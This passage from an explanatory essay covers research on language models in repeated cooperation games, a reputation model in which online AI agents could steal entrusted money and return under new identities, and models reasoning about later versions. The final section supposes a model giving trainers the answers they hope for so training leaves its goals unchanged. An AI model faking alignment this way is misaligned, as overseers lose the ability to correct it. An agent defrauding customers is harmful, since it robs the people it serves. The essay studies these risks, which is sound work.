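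This test doesn't show why a bad record has such an effect. A player who holds grudges would respond this way, and so would a model that continues the pattern in the text. A sensible conditional cooperator might too, since the invented records show a partner who has earned trust.

When a player with an 80-round memory played one with a two-round memory, the player with the longer memory cooperated less. The gap reached 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. Both players were copies of the same model and had the same time horizon, so differences in character or horizon can't explain the gap.

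The models' written reasoning also changed. Words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, but words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the long term. To test whether such reasoning affected cooperation, the experimenters trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation in the trust game, which the training had not covered, rose from 35% to 100%. The experimenters selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may partly have just learned to cooperate.

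Reasoning could also reduce cooperation. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it chose without writing out its reasons, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The experimenters found that the written reasoning often listed past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

*The Memory Curse* cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which too long a memory also reduced cooperation among human players. Of the four accounts in the earlier sections, only imitation of people predicts grudges, so it gains some support here, although it did poorly in the games with an announced end. All seven models are well behind the strongest ones now in use, however, and the larger models did not consistently do better. Cooperation collapsed in the public goods game with GPT-OSS-120B, just as it did with the smaller GPT-OSS model.

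### A reputation the agent can spend

Players in these games can't escape their records, but agents that sell their services online may be able to do so by starting again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse this problem with a mathematical model in *Tempting the Agent*.

An agent in the model has a rating and a track record. Customers entrust more business to an agent with a high rating backed by a long record. In each period, the agent can serve them honestly for a fee and keep its reputation, or steal some of the money they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it either continues with a damaged reputation or returns under a new identity.

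A simplified version shows what the agent has to compare. Let v be the value of the business it handles each week, f the fee it charges as a share of v, and θ the share it could steal. Suppose that setting up a new identity costs K, that the agent then earns nothing for n weeks, and that its old level of business returns after that. If it cheats, it loses this week's fee and those of the next n weeks. Cheating pays when

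θv > (n + 1)fv + K.

Suppose an agent charges a 5% fee on the money it handles each week and could steal 80% of that money. After stealing, it would need ten weeks to rebuild and $5,000 to set up again. If it handles $10,000 a week, it could steal $8,000 but would lose $10,500: $5,000 in setup costs and $5,500 in fees for the week of the theft and the ten weeks of rebuilding. It therefore stays honest. If it handles $30,000 a week, it could steal $24,000 at a cost of $21,500, so it cheats. Stealing becomes profitable when the agent handles more than $20,000 a week.

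This agent became dishonest because it was successful. A good reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but also more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if the amount within reach rises faster than the future income that honesty protects. In that case, a long record of good service doesn't rule out theft and may even make it worthwhile.

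Human sellers on eBay also received more bad ratings shortly before they quit, but an agent's owner doesn't have to leave the market. The owner can cheat under one identity whenever that is profitable, abandon it, and start again under another. Public blockchains make this especially easy. A standard called ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, gives agents a public identity that customers can rate, but it doesn't link that identity to a verified person or company.

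In the model, stopping cheats from changing their names makes cheating more tempting if they keep most of their track record. Suppose the agent in the example could keep its old name, pay nothing to set up again and recover its business in four weeks. By stealing four-fifths of one week's business, it would lose only five weeks' fees, which equal a quarter of a week's business. Cheating would then be profitable at any size. The prospect of losing its record deters the agent, so a marketplace has to make sure that misconduct wipes the record out and that a new one takes a long time to build.

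A deposit can also help, like the bond Becker and Stigler proposed for police officers. If the agent in the first example had to deposit a quarter of its weekly business and would lose the deposit for stealing, stealing would be unprofitable at any size. But Gatta and colleagues show that deposits also make honest work less valuable, because they tie up money an honest agent could use elsewhere.

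Their model describes incentives and doesn't test how any language model behaves. The incentives apply mainly to the owner, who controls the agent and collects the money, so they influence an instance only if the owner responds by choosing a more honest model or giving it better instructions.

### Acting for later versions

A model might also look beyond its current task even if it has no memory or reputation. During training, a model's answers affect the weights of later versions. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes take this into account, and that some describe these later versions as their future selves.

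A model that chooses an answer because of how the score will change its weights expects the answer to have effects after the training episode ends. The end of the episode is therefore not a final round for the model, even though it will take no further turn in that conversation.

Such a model might be trying to protect goals its developers want it to have, but it could use the same reasoning to preserve bad ones. It might give the answers its trainers hope for so that training doesn't change its goals, much as a corrupt mayor might behave well in his first term to win reelection.
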